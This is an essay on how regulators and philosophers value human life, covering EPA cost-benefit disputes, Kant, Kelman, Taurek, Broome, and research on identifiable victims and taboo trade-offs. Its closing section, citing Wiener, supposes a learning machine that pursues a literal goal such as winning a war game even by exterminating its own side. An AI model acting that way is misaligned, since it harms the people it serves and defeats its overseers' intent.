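The EPA later took the same approach when it repealed the 2024 limits on mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants, counting the cost savings but putting no money value on health. The National Law Review's *The EPA’s MATS Repeal May Signal a Broader Shift on Ancillary Benefits* (2026) reports that health and environmental groups and a coalition of states challenged the repeal in March 2026, and that the federal appeals court in Washington combined their cases. The presidential orders don't give the challengers a right to sue, but courts can overturn a decision if an agency entirely ignored an important part of the problem. The judges may therefore ask why the EPA left out health benefits it already knew how to estimate.

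Twenty-one states sued on 1 October over the Environmental Protection Agency's repeal of limits on carbon emissions from power plants. The agency expects the repeal to save the industry more than $300 billion. The states accuse the agency of failing to consider the health and climate costs properly, according to Boston 25 News' *States and cities sue over Trump's EPA eliminating rule that limits emissions*.

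The agency also stood by its turbine decision in a notice dated 4 December 2026, rejecting the environmental groups' objections to the missing health estimates and denying a related petition from the Institute for Policy Integrity. But it agreed to reconsider three narrower points about emission limits and permits, according to Headwaters Wire's *EPA denies one petition, partially denies another on turbine emission standards* (2026). Opponents have 60 days from the notice's publication to take the matter to the same appeals court, and the rule remains in force meanwhile.

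## The argument that a person's worth is not a price

An official who uses $10 million per life without believing that a life is worth $10 million needs some other account of what a life is worth. The best-known one comes from the German philosopher Immanuel Kant, who claims in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that everything has either a price or a dignity. A thing has a price if something equivalent can replace it, and a dignity if it is above all price and has no equivalent.

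In the next lines, which McManus quotes in *Kant's Theory of Human Dignity*, Kant describes two kinds of price. Things that serve general human needs have a market price, and things that only suit someone's taste have a "fancy price". His examples are human qualities. Skill and hard work have a market price, wit and imagination have a fancy price, and keeping promises on principle has dignity. So Kant did not object to wages. The factory worker's $60,000 is the price of her skill and effort, which another machinist could supply.

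According to Kant, "humanity insofar as it is capable of morality" has no price. Capener identifies this capacity with autonomy, the ability to direct oneself by moral reasons. This condition is awkward because newborn babies and people with severe dementia don't meet it, and most people who appeal to dignity today want to include them.

### Dignity as a quantity and dignity as a status

"Above all price" might mean infinitely valuable. If so, the guard's benefit is 0.2 × ∞ = ∞, and the owner has to buy it whatever it costs, just as if life had lexical priority over money. Other results are stranger:

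- A warning sticker that averts one ten-millionth of an expected death also has an infinite benefit, so the guard is no better than the sticker.
- Saving five workers is no better than saving one, since 5 × ∞ = ∞.
- Killing one worker to save five others changes the total by 5 × ∞ − ∞, which has no defined value, so the calculation can't condemn the killing.

In some number systems, five infinite amounts are larger than one. An owner who used such a system could prefer the guard to the sticker, but he would still have to spend everything on safety, and killing one worker to save five would now count as a clear gain. Giving every life the same infinite value also fits badly with Kant's definition, because it would make one worker an exact equivalent for another, and Kant held that a person has no equivalent.

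In *The dignity of humanity*, Bader rejects the idea that dignity is an amount of value and prefers to speak of the "status" of humanity. Kant thought people should act only on principles that everyone could adopt. Bader proposes, roughly, that a being has dignity because its humanity makes it one of that "everyone". A worker either belongs or doesn't, and five workers don't belong five times as much as one. Their status limits how others may treat them, and in particular, nobody may use them merely as a means.

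If dignity is a status, the absurd results disappear, because a status can't be multiplied. An owner who turns down a $100 million safety guard doesn't use the workers merely as a means, and workers who would rather keep their money than pay for one don't use themselves that way either. The owner would use them merely as a means if he hid the danger from them, or if he counted the money saved on pensions they wouldn't live to draw as a benefit of the machine.

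The drawback is that the owner can't tell from a worker's status how much to spend. Kant thought that people have a duty to help others, but with some latitude about how much to do. Two owners who respect their workers equally could still disagree about the $1,000,000 guard and need a guide to settle it. They could use the VSL without violating anyone's dignity, provided that they treat it as a price for reducing risks and not as a price for workers.

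### Means, ends and the source of value

*Two distinctions in goodness* (Korsgaard, 1983) separates whether people value a thing as an end or as a means from whether its value comes from itself or from something else. Together, the two distinctions give four combinations. People who object to treating a person as a means often add that she has intrinsic value, as if the two points were the same.

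| | Value comes from something else (extrinsic) | Value comes from the thing itself (intrinsic) |
|---|---|---|
| Valued as a means (instrumental) | A ten-dollar bill | A woman whom a slave-owner values only for her work |
| Valued as an end (final) | A beautifully enamelled frying pan | The same woman, as her friends value her |

In Korsgaard's example, the owner of a frying pan may treasure it for its own sake, though she wouldn't if nobody cooked. Anyone who treats the two distinctions as one has to say that the pan is only a device for producing pleasure, because its goodness depends on the pleasure it gives. Korsgaard credits both Kant and the English philosopher G. E. Moore with avoiding this mistake. But Moore thought that a thing's goodness as an end never depends on anyone's interest in it, while Korsgaard agrees with Kant that a rational choice can make a thing good.

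The slave-owner correctly notices that the woman's work is useful. His mistake is to value her only for that, when her worth doesn't come from her usefulness. Patients value a surgeon as a means to getting well, and they do her no wrong if they also respect her refusal to operate on a Sunday. Similarly, the human-capital method misleads only when someone treats a worker's usefulness as her whole worth.

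If choosing things can make them good, a person's worth might also seem to depend on whether somebody values her. Langton (2007) examines this through Maria von Herbert, an Austrian woman who wrote to Kant in despair, and asks whether someone like her has value "in herself". Measured by willingness to pay, a worker so depressed that she would pay nothing for a safer machine has a VSL of zero, but hardly anyone would conclude that the owner may leave her side of the machine unguarded. Agencies avoid this problem by using an average, but the better reason for protecting her is that her life still has worth even though she can't see it.

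### Valuing things in different ways

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), argues that people should value goods in different ways, not only in different amounts. Tools are for use, beautiful things deserve appreciation, and people deserve respect and sometimes love. On her account, acting rationally means acting in a way that adequately expresses these attitudes. If a man tells a friend that their friendship is worth $40,000 to him, raising the figure to $400,000 won't repair the damage, because the friend objects to having the friendship priced at all.

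Anderson applies this to the wage studies behind the VSL. A father who takes a dangerous job to support his children shows that he feels responsible for them, and it would be a mistake to read his pay as a measure of how little he values his own life. Lohmann (1997), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis*, adds that analysts use one scale to compare things that nobody has experience comparing in that way.

Anderson's theory explains very well why a higher price so often fails to calm people who object to a price. It helps less in deciding whether to buy the guard. A mother who loves her two children in the right way still has only one free evening to divide between them, and an owner who respects his workers still has to decide whether $1,000,000 is too much. Anderson would rather have people settle such things by discussion than have an analyst infer the answer from their pay. A thousand workers could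 meet to discuss one machine, but they would first want to know what the guard costs and how much safer it would make them, and anyone who voted against it would be saying that $1,000 each was too much.

### Kelman's objections

The most widely discussed ethical attack on the method is *Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1981), an article by the political scientist Steven Kelman. Kelman starts with the idea that an action is right if its benefits exceed its costs. He describes an old man in Nazi Germany who is considering speaking out against Hitler. Doing so would cost him his pension and achieve nothing, because nobody listens to him. The costs exceed the benefits, but Kelman doesn't think speaking out would be wrong.

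In another of his cases, a police chief and a prosecutor frame an innocent man to deter thieves. Both are about to retire, and nobody will find out. The deterrence might prevent more suffering than the man endures in prison, but framing him would still be wrong. An economist can't fix the calculation by counting people's satisfaction at doing the right thing, because the calculation was supposed to determine what the right thing was.

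These cases show that cost-benefit analysis is not a complete theory of right and wrong, but they differ greatly from the case of the guard, which does not involve framing anyone. Kelman accepts that comparing benefits with costs is enough for a broad range of decisions. He treats safety at work differently because workers may have a right to it. But a right to a workplace with no risk would force the factory to close, and setting any looser limit requires considering cost again.

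Kelman's objection to the measurements is more damaging. If the owner has a right to run the machine unguarded, the analyst should ask what each worker would pay for a guard. If the workers have a right to the guard, the analyst should ask what each would accept to go without it. In theory the two sums are almost equal for such small risks, but Kelman points to evidence that people usually demand far more to accept a loss than they would pay for an improvement. Suppose a guard costs $1,000 per worker, and a worker would pay $800 for it but would want $3,000 to give it up. The guard is worth its cost by the second figure but not by the first. The analyst therefore has to decide who has the right before doing the sum, and better statistics won't help with that decision.

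Kelman also denies that governments should copy the values people reveal in their private choices. People who show racial prejudice may support laws against discrimination, and people who take foolish risks may want their government to show more reverence for life than they do. This is a good argument for a higher figure but a weaker one for having no figure, because someone still has to pay for the extra protection.

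Finally, Kelman thinks that pricing a thing can make people value it less. He argues that calling something "not for sale" protects its value, and that praise anyone can buy is worth very little. He supports this with anecdotes and analogies, not measurements, and pricing could have the opposite effect. When Philip Morris's consultants published a figure for the savings from early deaths, the public thought less of the company but no less of pensioners.

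The article drew a record number of replies from readers of *Regulation*, the magazine that published it, and the next issue printed some of them as *Defending Cost-Benefit Analysis*. In one, the economist Robert Solow pointed out that nobody needs cost-benefit analysis unless society has to give up some of one good thing to get more of another. Kelman hadn't denied that such choices exist, but he wanted officials to make them by judgement, without fixing a rate of exchange in advance. He wrote that if a regulation costs $1 billion and saves 100 lives, the $10 million per life merely reflects the official's decision and didn't cause it. This is probably true of many officials, but several such judgements together can still save fewer lives than the same money could have saved if spent differently.

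### Ackerman and Heinzerling, and the replies

Frank Ackerman, an economist, and Lisa Heinzerling, the law professor who criticised the comparison of 500 life-saving measures, updated the case against pricing lives in their book *Priceless* (2004). They argue that the VSL replaces the important question of whether to let people die with an easier one about what people pay to avoid tiny risks. By the end of the year, pollution has killed some people, not just exposed them to a small risk.

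The law professor Cass Sunstein, who oversaw American regulation under President Obama, replies that regulators also have to decide before the year begins, when all they can change is the risk. On his view, the VSL is a price for risk, not a judgment of what anyone's life is worth. If people would pay $142 to remove a small risk and the government makes them pay $500, they lose money they would rather have spent on something else. Sunstein's *Some Costs & Benefits of Cost-Benefit Analysis* describes the fear among the method's defenders that regulation by dogma, intuition and interest-group power would replace it.

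The reply works best when the people who get the protection also pay for it, which Sunstein regards as the easy case. When a polluter should pay instead, the reply is open to the same objection as the climate economists' low values for poor countries.

Ackerman and Heinzerling also object to discounting because it can give distant deaths very little weight. At 3 percent a year, a death in 100 years counts for about a nineteenth of a death today. They accept that it makes sense to discount money, because people can invest it, but nobody can invest a life. In 1983, Emmett Keeler and Shan Cretin had already identified a problem with discounting money but not deaths. If $1 million grows to $1.03 million by next year, it will buy 3 percent more safety then. An agency using this method will therefore always do better by waiting, so it will never save anyone. That is a strong reason to use the same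 rate for both in this kind of calculation, but it doesn't show that a death matters less because it happens later.

Matthew Adler and Eric Posner, also law professors, defend the method but claim less for it. Their *New Foundations of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2006) treats it as a rough way of finding out whether a policy makes people better off overall. They think this matters morally, but rights and fairness may matter too. They would also have agencies disregard preferences that rest on false beliefs. The philosopher Daniel Hausman similarly argues that people's preferences are evidence of what is good for them only if they are well informed and judging their own interests. What a worker says she would pay is therefore poor evidence if she has never seen the machine's accident record.

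Most of Kelman's examples don't count against this modest version, since an official can accept the calculation and still refuse to frame an innocent man. Shrader-Frechette, in *A Defense of Risk Cost Benefit Analysis*, goes further and argues that the method can be useful to environmentalists, who are often its fiercest critics. The economist Tyler Cowen finds it more reasonable to treat efficiency as one consideration among many, but warns that the idea then has "little bite" as a way of reforming regulation. If the guard's costs exceed its benefits by $200,000, for example, somebody still has to decide whether fairness to the workers is worth that much.

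### The case for counting

Consequentialists think a life matters because of the good it contains, such as pleasure, friendship and achievement. This view explains why a worker who dies at 20 usually loses more than one who dies at 90, which people's equal status can't explain.

Consequentialists also have a powerful argument against refusing to compare lives. Suppose an official has $10 million. Spending it all on road repairs would save two lives, and spending it all on vaccines would save ten. If she thinks comparing those lives would be degrading and gives each programme half the money, she saves six people. Four more people die than if she had spent everything on vaccines, and those who die as a result might reasonably object that her refusal to compare did not protect their dignity.

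The weak point of judging outcomes only by total wellbeing is that it treats people as replaceable. If a worker dies and a couple then have a child who lives equally well, the world is no worse on this view, apart from the grief. That makes one person an equivalent for another, which Kant denied. Some consequentialists reply that a loss to someone who exists counts for more than a gain to someone who would otherwise never have existed.

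### Whether the numbers count

The official's choice seems easy because ten is more than two. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, denies that the larger number settles such a choice. He borrows a case from the philosopher Philippa Foot. Somebody owns a supply of a drug that six people need to survive. Five of them need a fifth of it each, and the sixth, David, needs all of it. Most people would save the five. Taurek would toss a coin to give each person an equal chance, and he would do the same with fifty people in place of the five.

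Suppose the drug belongs to David. Taurek thinks David may keep it, and that if someone told him it would be worse for five people to die than one, he could fairly ask, "Worse for whom?" Dying would be worse for each of the five, and for David, but nobody would suffer five deaths. Taurek then argues that if David may save himself, someone else who owns the drug may give it to him. He admits that the number would matter if he were rescuing objects from a fire, because five equally valuable objects are worth five times as much to him as one. But he wants to save people because of what they stand to lose, and each person stands to lose only their own life.

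Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replies that David's permission applies only to saving himself. Most people think that a man may save his own arm instead of a stranger's life. It doesn't follow that a bystander, who would lose nothing either way, may save one stranger's arm instead of another stranger's life. Taurek accepts that it does follow. Parfit can think of nobody else who believes both that people may give their own interests priority and that anyone else may give those interests the same priority.

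Parfit also defends adding up suffering across people. Fifty headaches in one person's life can together be worse than one migraine, and everyone understands the claim that they involve more suffering. The claim means the same thing when fifty people have one headache each. Nobody feels all fifty headaches at once in either case. Parfit thinks equal respect supports saving the five: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

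Flipping the coin saves three people on average (half of five plus half of one), while giving the drug to the five saves five. Later critics of Taurek also ask what the six would want before they knew who would be in which group. If chance will put five of them on one island and one on another, and a ship can reach only one island, sending it to the larger group gives each person a five in six chance of living, compared with one in two if a coin decides. All six would choose the larger group. David might reply that he never took part in such a lottery, since his body always needed the whole dose. The factory's workers can't give that reply, because none of them knows whom the machine will kill.

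Taurek has a point about very unequal losses. Parfit considers the view that it is more urgent to prevent one person's agony than any number of minor pains, even if the minor pains are worse in total. But a rule of comparing losses one person at a time becomes very expensive when applied to money, and Taurek stops short of such a rule. Suppose the government could spread the cost of the guard over 100 million taxpayers. Each worker gains safety that is worth $2,840 to her, so if the government always favoured the person with the most at stake, it could take up to $2,840 from every taxpayer and spend as much as $284 billion to avert 0.2 expected deaths. Lawlor (2006), in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, takes a middle position in which numbers and equal chances both matter and neither always decides.

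### Killing and failing to save

People who think numbers count don't usually think they justify killing. *Taurek's Three Arguments*, a teaching handout from the University of Pittsburgh, compares Foot's drug case with one in which a surgeon could save five patients who need organs by killing one healthy person. Foot would give the drug to the five but would not take the organs. The handout explains the difference by separating charity, which responds to needs, from justice, which respects rights. The five patients' needs are great, but the healthy person has a right not to be killed, and rights come first. Taurek, who gives the numbers no weight, also opposes the killing. He says the five strangers would be murderers if they attacked David and took his drug.

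The same reasoning explains why setting an acceptable price for preventing a death does not make it acceptable to kill someone to save that amount. An owner who leaves the guard off a machine saves $5 million per expected death. If he saved $5 million by pushing one worker into the machine, the rate would be the same, but nobody would think the two acts were equally bad.

But if the owner's machine kills a worker, he will have helped to cause her death, not merely failed to rescue her. If the right not to be killed were also a right not to face any risk from other people, nobody could drive a car. People who believe in such rights therefore have to explain which risks are allowed, and they usually appeal to consent, reasonable precautions or a fair share of the benefits. A worker who knows about the danger, is paid extra for it and could find another job has much less to complain about than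 one who was never told. On this view, whether the owner wrongs the workers depends on facts that the price per death leaves out.

Consequentialists mostly agree that the surgeon and the owner shouldn't kill, but they give different reasons. Some point to the effects. If surgeons killed healthy people for their organs, people would be afraid to go to hospital, and more would die than the organs could save. Others judge rules instead of single acts. They argue that a firm rule against killing does more good than letting people kill whenever they calculate that the benefits outweigh the harm, because people make mistakes and think too well of themselves. A third group lets each person count the killings he commits as worse than those committed by others, so he shouldn't kill one person even to stop somebody else killing two.

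Kelman's framed man is a hard case for the explanation from effects, because Kelman stipulates that nobody will find out. With no fear or loss of trust to count, the benefits may exceed the harm. A believer in rights can say that framing him is wrong anyway, and that the secrecy makes it worse. A consequentialist can reply that in real life nobody who plans to frame someone can be sure that it will stay secret or do any good. That is a sound reason never to try it, but it explains the wrong by the planner's uncertainty rather than by what he does to the innocent man.

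## Why known victims and open calculation provoke objection

People accept modest sums for small risks but no sum for certain death. Broome (1978), in *Trying to Value a Life*, argued that economists had exploited this gap. Suppose the owners of five identical factories leave out the guard and instead pay each of their 5,000 workers $2,840, which is what the guard would be worth to her at a VSL of $14.2 million. On average, one worker dies whom the guard would have saved. She took the $2,840, but she would have refused any sum if she had known that she would be the one to die.

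Broome was arguing against the economist E. J. Mishan, who treated cost-benefit analysis as a test of whether compensation could leave nobody worse off. To keep a single death from giving a project an infinite cost, Mishan counted only the money people would accept beforehand for the added risk. Broome replied that the government already knows somebody will die, and that this person would refuse any sum if she knew it would be her. He called counting only the smaller sums people would accept for the risk a "deliberate and unfair use of people's ignorance".

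Several of his examples show how much depends on what people happen to know:

- A government plans to close the only treatment centre for a rare disease that is fatal without treatment. A computer has put the names of those who will die in a sealed box. While the box stays shut, small payments are enough to compensate everyone for the risk, but once somebody opens it, no payment is enough.
- One project will kill a known person and another will kill 1,000 unknown people. In a country of 50 million, each person's risk from the second project is 1 in 50,000, for which they might want $284. The total is $14.2 billion, which is finite, so the method favours killing the thousand.
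- People may ignore a 1 in 10 million risk and ask for nothing. The same country could then kill five people at random and count their deaths as costless.

Agencies avoid the last result by multiplying an average value by the number of expected deaths. At $14.2 million each, five expected deaths are valued at $71 million, regardless of what people would say about a 1 in 10 million risk. This method doesn't help with the other two examples, where the problem comes from treating known and unknown victims differently.

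Broome thought that money was a poor measure of death, so a compensation test could never settle whether a fatal project was worthwhile. He asked readers to suppose that no number of roses could compensate a person for a day of rain. This would show only that roses are a poor measure of fine weather, not that fine weather is infinitely valuable. Likewise, he did not conclude that a life is infinitely valuable, or that a government may never do anything that will kill someone. He has since argued for comparing people's wellbeing directly. In *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon*, he criticises the EPA for valuing the lives that climate change will cut short by what people would pay, with no adjustment for how rich they are.

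### Judging a risk before or after the outcome

Other economists answered Broome in 1979, including James Buchanan and Roger Faith, and Jones-Lee (1979) in *Trying to value a life*. They defended the ex ante view, which judges a project by the risks people face at the time of the decision. Broome had taken the ex post view, which looks at what eventually happens to each person.

Fire insurance shows the appeal of the ex ante view. A homeowner pays $1,000 for a policy and her house doesn't burn down. She would have kept the money if she had known, but buying the policy was still sensible. Similarly, a worker who accepts $2,840 for a small risk may have made a good choice and then been unlucky.

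Broome can accept all of this. He objected to the claim that compensation leaves nobody worse off, and after the accident one worker plainly is. Defenders of the ex ante view have to claim instead that the project improved everybody's prospects. That may be a good enough justification, but it works only if the workers actually received the money. Insurance also helps to explain what is wrong with the sealed box. An insurer commits fraud if it sells a homeowner a policy while hiding a report that proves her house can't burn.

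Philosophers have continued the argument within contractualism, a theory associated with T. M. Scanlon. On this theory, an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. People object on their own behalf, and many small objections don't add up to a large one. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante version with a case about a virus that will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. There is time to produce only one type of vaccine:

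- A safe vaccine would save every child but leave each with one paralysed leg.
- A risky vaccine would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of full protection and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death.
- A selective vaccine would fully protect 999,000 children and do nothing for the other 1,000, whom doctors have already identified from their genes.

About 1,000 children die with either the risky or the selective vaccine. Frick thinks the risky one is easy to justify to every child, because each has better prospects with it than with the safe one. The selective vaccine is much harder to justify to the 1,000 identified children, who would certainly die so that others could avoid a limp.

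*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) presents the choice between two versions of contractualism as a dilemma. If people can object on the basis of what eventually happens to them (the ex post version), most public policy is hard to justify, since almost any large project will kill someone. If they can object only to their prospects (the ex ante version), contractualism becomes hard to distinguish from cost-benefit analysis. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, criticizes the ex ante version for giving weight to facts about identity that shouldn't matter. He proposes comparing both the harms people eventually suffer and the risks they have to live with.

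*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* answers Broome more directly. It argues that objective risk, where the outcome is still open, should weaken a person's complaint, but that risk that exists only because somebody lacks information should not. The people named in the sealed box already have the disease, so nothing about their fate is left to chance, and their complaint is as strong as if someone had read out their names. Chance probably still determines which worker's sleeve will catch in the machine three years from now, so on this view the workers' complaints are weaker.

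This is a good reason to treat the factory differently from the box, but the two cases are hard to separate in practice. One worker may already have an undiagnosed tremor that makes an accident far more likely. Broome thought that people could remove much, perhaps all, of their ignorance about the future by looking more closely at the present. If they could remove all of it, there would be no objective risk to distinguish the two cases.

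*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante version can't explain why victims of useful but risky activities should get compensation. If the worker's good prospects fully justified the risk to her, the owner would owe her family nothing further when she died. Most people think the owner would owe them something, so what happens to her must matter as well as her chances.

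### Giving to one child or to millions

Schelling wrote in his 1968 essay that the death of a particular person arouses anxiety, guilt and awe, most of which disappear when the death is statistical. The standard example is Jessica McClure, a toddler who fell down a well in Texas in 1987. The public sent more than $700,000 for her rescue. But people know much more about a child in the news than about a statistic, so they might be responding to her age or her face rather than to the fact that she is a particular person.

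In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) used a game with 76 students to test whether people give more when the recipient has already been chosen, even if they don't know who it is. Players started with $10 in tokens, and half of them then lost the money by drawing a card. Those who kept their money could share it with one player who had lost. Some drew that player's number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it just afterwards. Nobody learned whose number it was. Students who drew the number first gave $3.42 on average, and the others gave $2.12.

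They then tried a similar test with a real charity. They paid 234 people around Pittsburgh $5 each to fill out a survey, and gave them a letter from Habitat for Humanity, which builds houses for poor families. The letter described four families and said, depending on the version, that the charity had already chosen one of them for a new house or that it would choose one. Neither version named the family. People gave $2.93 on average when the charity had already chosen and $2.33 when it hadn't, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

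In a better-known experiment, reported in *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) paid 121 people on a Pennsylvania campus $5 each and invited them to give some of it to Save the Children. Some saw a photograph of Rokia, a real seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. Others read statistics, including one that more than 11 million people in Ethiopia needed food. Half of each group first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics.

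| | Average gift without the lesson | Average gift with the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Rokia | $2.83 | $1.36 |
| Statistics | $1.17 | $1.26 |

The lesson made people more consistent, but only because they became less generous to Rokia. In another experiment, adding the statistics to Rokia's story cut the average gift from $2.38 to $1.43. In a third, people who had just done some sums gave her $1.19, while people who had just described their feelings gave $2.34. Neither exercise much changed what people gave in response to the statistics. Small and colleagues concluded that careful thought weakens sympathy for one victim without creating any for the victims described by statistics.

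Later researchers have struggled to find the effect. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, repeated the Rokia research and found no difference between donations for the identified child and donations in response to statistics. Their margin of error allows for an effect that explains at most 0.3 percent of the variation in donations. Ilana Ritov and Tehila Kogut reported in 2005 that people offered more to a single identified sick child than to an unidentified child or a group. When other researchers repeated one of their studies with 1,835 Americans, neither identifying the children nor reducing their number to one made a detectable difference.

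A 2016 meta-analysis of 41 results found a correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, so identification explained about a quarter of 1 percent of the variation in how much people helped. The effect seemed reliable mainly when the victim was a single child, shown in a photograph, who was poor and not to blame. When Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same results to allow for publication bias, the correlation fell to 0.002.

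Two related findings have held up somewhat better. *Helping one or helping many?*, a separate meta-analysis with 13,259 participants, found that people tend to help less as the group in need grows, although *The elusive power of the individual victim* found no difference between appeals for one victim and for many. Identified victims also seem to affect people's feelings. In the experiments in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, they aroused the expected emotions but did not reliably raise donations.

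So a photograph and a name probably add little to an ordinary charity appeal. These experiments are weaker evidence about emergencies, because someone deciding whether to give a stranger two dollars or three is in a very different position from a mine manager who can hear people tapping on a pipe. The money sent to Jessica McClure doesn't prove a general rule either, because most children in danger never become famous and people remember the few who do.

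### Weighing a child against a hospital budget

People also object to how others decide. A taboo trade-off exchanges something sacred, such as a life, for something ordinary, such as money. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) asked people to judge a hospital administrator facing such a trade-off. Five-year-old Johnny will die without a liver transplant that costs the hospital $1 million. The administrator can pay for it or spend the money on other things, such as better equipment and higher salaries to attract good doctors.

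Participants thought well of the administrator when he quickly chose to save Johnny, and were outraged when he chose the hospital's other needs. They thought less of him if he took a long time to decide, even if he saved Johnny, as though he should not have needed to think about it. Taking part also seemed to make them want to reaffirm their own values, for instance by supporting organ donation. The researchers called this moral cleansing.

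In another version of the story, two boys need a liver and only one liver is available. The administrator has to weigh one life against another, which the researchers called a tragic trade-off. Participants now thought better of him if he deliberated for a long time, because it showed that he took both boys seriously.

The difference between the two cases depends heavily on how the money is described. Suppose the hospital would use the $1 million to treat infections faster, which would save four other patients. The administrator then has to choose between Johnny and four people whose names he doesn't know, and taking time over the decision looks responsible. But the better equipment might have been for treating infections faster. The budget, the transplant and the number of deaths could be the same in both descriptions.

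Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once somebody presents it as tragic or routine. This can correct a mistaken objection if the money would have saved other people, but it can also be a trick. For example, an administrator who wants a new car park may call it an investment in patient care, and few people will check how many patients it saves.

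In *Taboo Trade-offs*, Fiske and Tetlock attribute the outrage to applying the rules of a market to a relationship that has different rules. This is why parents find the question "How much are your children worth?" offensive as well as hard to answer. It also helps explain why hesitation matters. A man who takes an hour to turn down $1 million for betraying a friend has made the choice his friend wanted, but he has also revealed that he considered the offer.

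Unlike that man, the hospital administrator has duties to all the patients, including those who haven't arrived yet. If he never hesitated to spend $1 million on one patient, he would soon have nothing left for the others. Johnny's father should be expected to spend the money without hesitating, but people are wrong to hold the administrator to the same standard.

### Jurors and companies that calculate

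Similar reactions can be very expensive in court. After passengers in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu suffered severe burns, a Los Angeles jury in 1999 ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. Viscusi attributes the award partly to the company's analysis of the risk of burns and the cost of changing the design.

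Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tested this reaction on almost 500 people eligible for jury service. Each read about a car accident and decided how to punish the manufacturer. In some versions the company had compared the cost of a safety improvement with the expected harm and decided against the improvement, while in others it had done no analysis. Participants awarded punitive damages more often when the company had done the analysis, and a sound analysis did not protect it.

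*Corporate Risk Analysis* reports that, even more oddly, participants increased the penalty when companies followed government practice and put a higher value on a life. The likely reason is anchoring, the tendency to base an estimate on whatever number comes to mind first. A juror who has no idea how large a punishment should be may start from the company's figure for a life and choose something larger.

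Suppose two factory owners each refuse the guard and then lose a worker. One valued a life at $2 million, which made the guard worth $400,000. The other valued a life at $4 million, which made it worth $800,000. The second owner came much closer to protecting the workers but should expect the larger fine. An owner who never considered the danger might be fined less than either. A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that it should not write down what a life is worth, or even study the risk.

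MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, thinks the results should surprise nobody after the public anger over the Ford memorandum. The jurors have a better case than Viscusi's results suggest. A written analysis proves that the company knew about the danger, and knowingly leaving people in danger is worse than failing to notice it. The company also keeps the money it saves, while its customers or workers bear the risk. By contrast, when a government decides against a crash barrier, the taxpayers who save the money are mostly the people who use the road.

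These are reasons to punish a company that hid a known danger or refused a repair that was clearly worth its cost. They don't explain why the punishment should rise with the value the company put on a life. Jurors also see an unrepresentative set of analyses. An owner who values a life at $8 million buys the guard, so nobody dies and no jury reads the calculation. Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* found that the state judges it sampled made fewer mistakes about risk than the jurors did and were less inclined to consider all risk unacceptable.

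### Whether to trust these reactions

The reaction to Broome's sealed box responds to something that matters. A government that keeps the box shut to save on compensation benefits from hiding the truth, and the people named inside can't protect themselves. Frick's selective vaccine also treats some children much worse than others, because the doctors know in advance that those 1,000 will get nothing from it. Discomfort at a known victim can therefore alert people to a harm they would miss if they looked only at average risks.

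Disgust at open calculation may also protect people. Someone who profits from a danger has a motive to underestimate it, and a patient is safer with doctors who would never consider what her organs might sell for. A strong taboo stops people before they begin to persuade themselves that the harm is acceptable. It works best against someone considering harming a person for gain, like the owner who could make money by letting the machine kill a named worker.

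The Habitat for Humanity letter fails the test because nobody was using the families, and one of them would get a house whichever letter the donor read. If people really gave more because the charity had already chosen a family, they were responding to something that didn't affect anyone's need. Small and Loewenstein argue that the same kind of sympathy misdirects aid, since the $700,000 sent to Jessica McClure could have saved hundreds of children if spent on preventive care.

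Small and colleagues offer a partial defence of giving to one child. The money for a famous victim might never have gone to preventive care, and donors who learn to distrust their sympathy may keep their money, as the people who read the lesson about Rokia mostly did. A charity that puts one child on its poster and spends the donations wherever they do most good might then help more people than one that prints only statistics. But this defence relies on the same experiments as the criticism, and if the child's photograph hardly affects donations, the charity gains little by using it and donors lose little by ignoring it.

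The reactions are least reliable when someone has to divide money among people who all need help. The owner who turned down the guard because the official value of a life was $4 million would spend $6 million to free a worker trapped in the machine. The same $6 million would buy guards for six factories and avert 1.2 expected deaths, while even a rescue that was certain to work would save one life.

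The workers might still want the owner to promise a rescue. If each of the 1,000 workers has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting trapped, the promise has an expected cost of $600,000, or $600 per worker. At $4 million a life, the added safety is worth only $400 to each of them. But they would also go to work every day knowing that nobody would leave them in the machine. If that assurance is worth another $200 to each worker, the owner can consistently refuse the guard and pay for the rescue. If it is worth less, the workers would prefer the money.

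## How a machine with a narrow objective treats a death

Whatever their faults, these reactions would stop most factory owners from killing a worker for money. A computer running the factory would have no such reactions unless somebody built in something similar. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), used a horror story about a death in a factory to explain the danger.

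In Jacobs's *The Monkey's Paw* (1902), an old soldier tries to burn a dried paw that grants its owner three wishes, but Mr White snatches it off the fire and keeps it against the soldier's advice. At his son Herbert's suggestion, White wishes for £200, enough to pay off the house. The next day a man from Herbert's firm tells the parents that Herbert has been killed, "caught in the machinery". The firm denies liability but offers them £200 in recognition of his services. White's wife makes him wish Herbert alive again. When something knocks at the door, White uses the last wish and the knocking stops.

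In *God and Golem, Inc* (1964), Wiener wrote that magic is "singularly literal-minded" and "grants what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". He expected automatic machines, especially those that learn, to behave the same way. If generals programmed one to win a war game, it would pursue victory even if that meant exterminating its own side, unless their definition of victory included survival.

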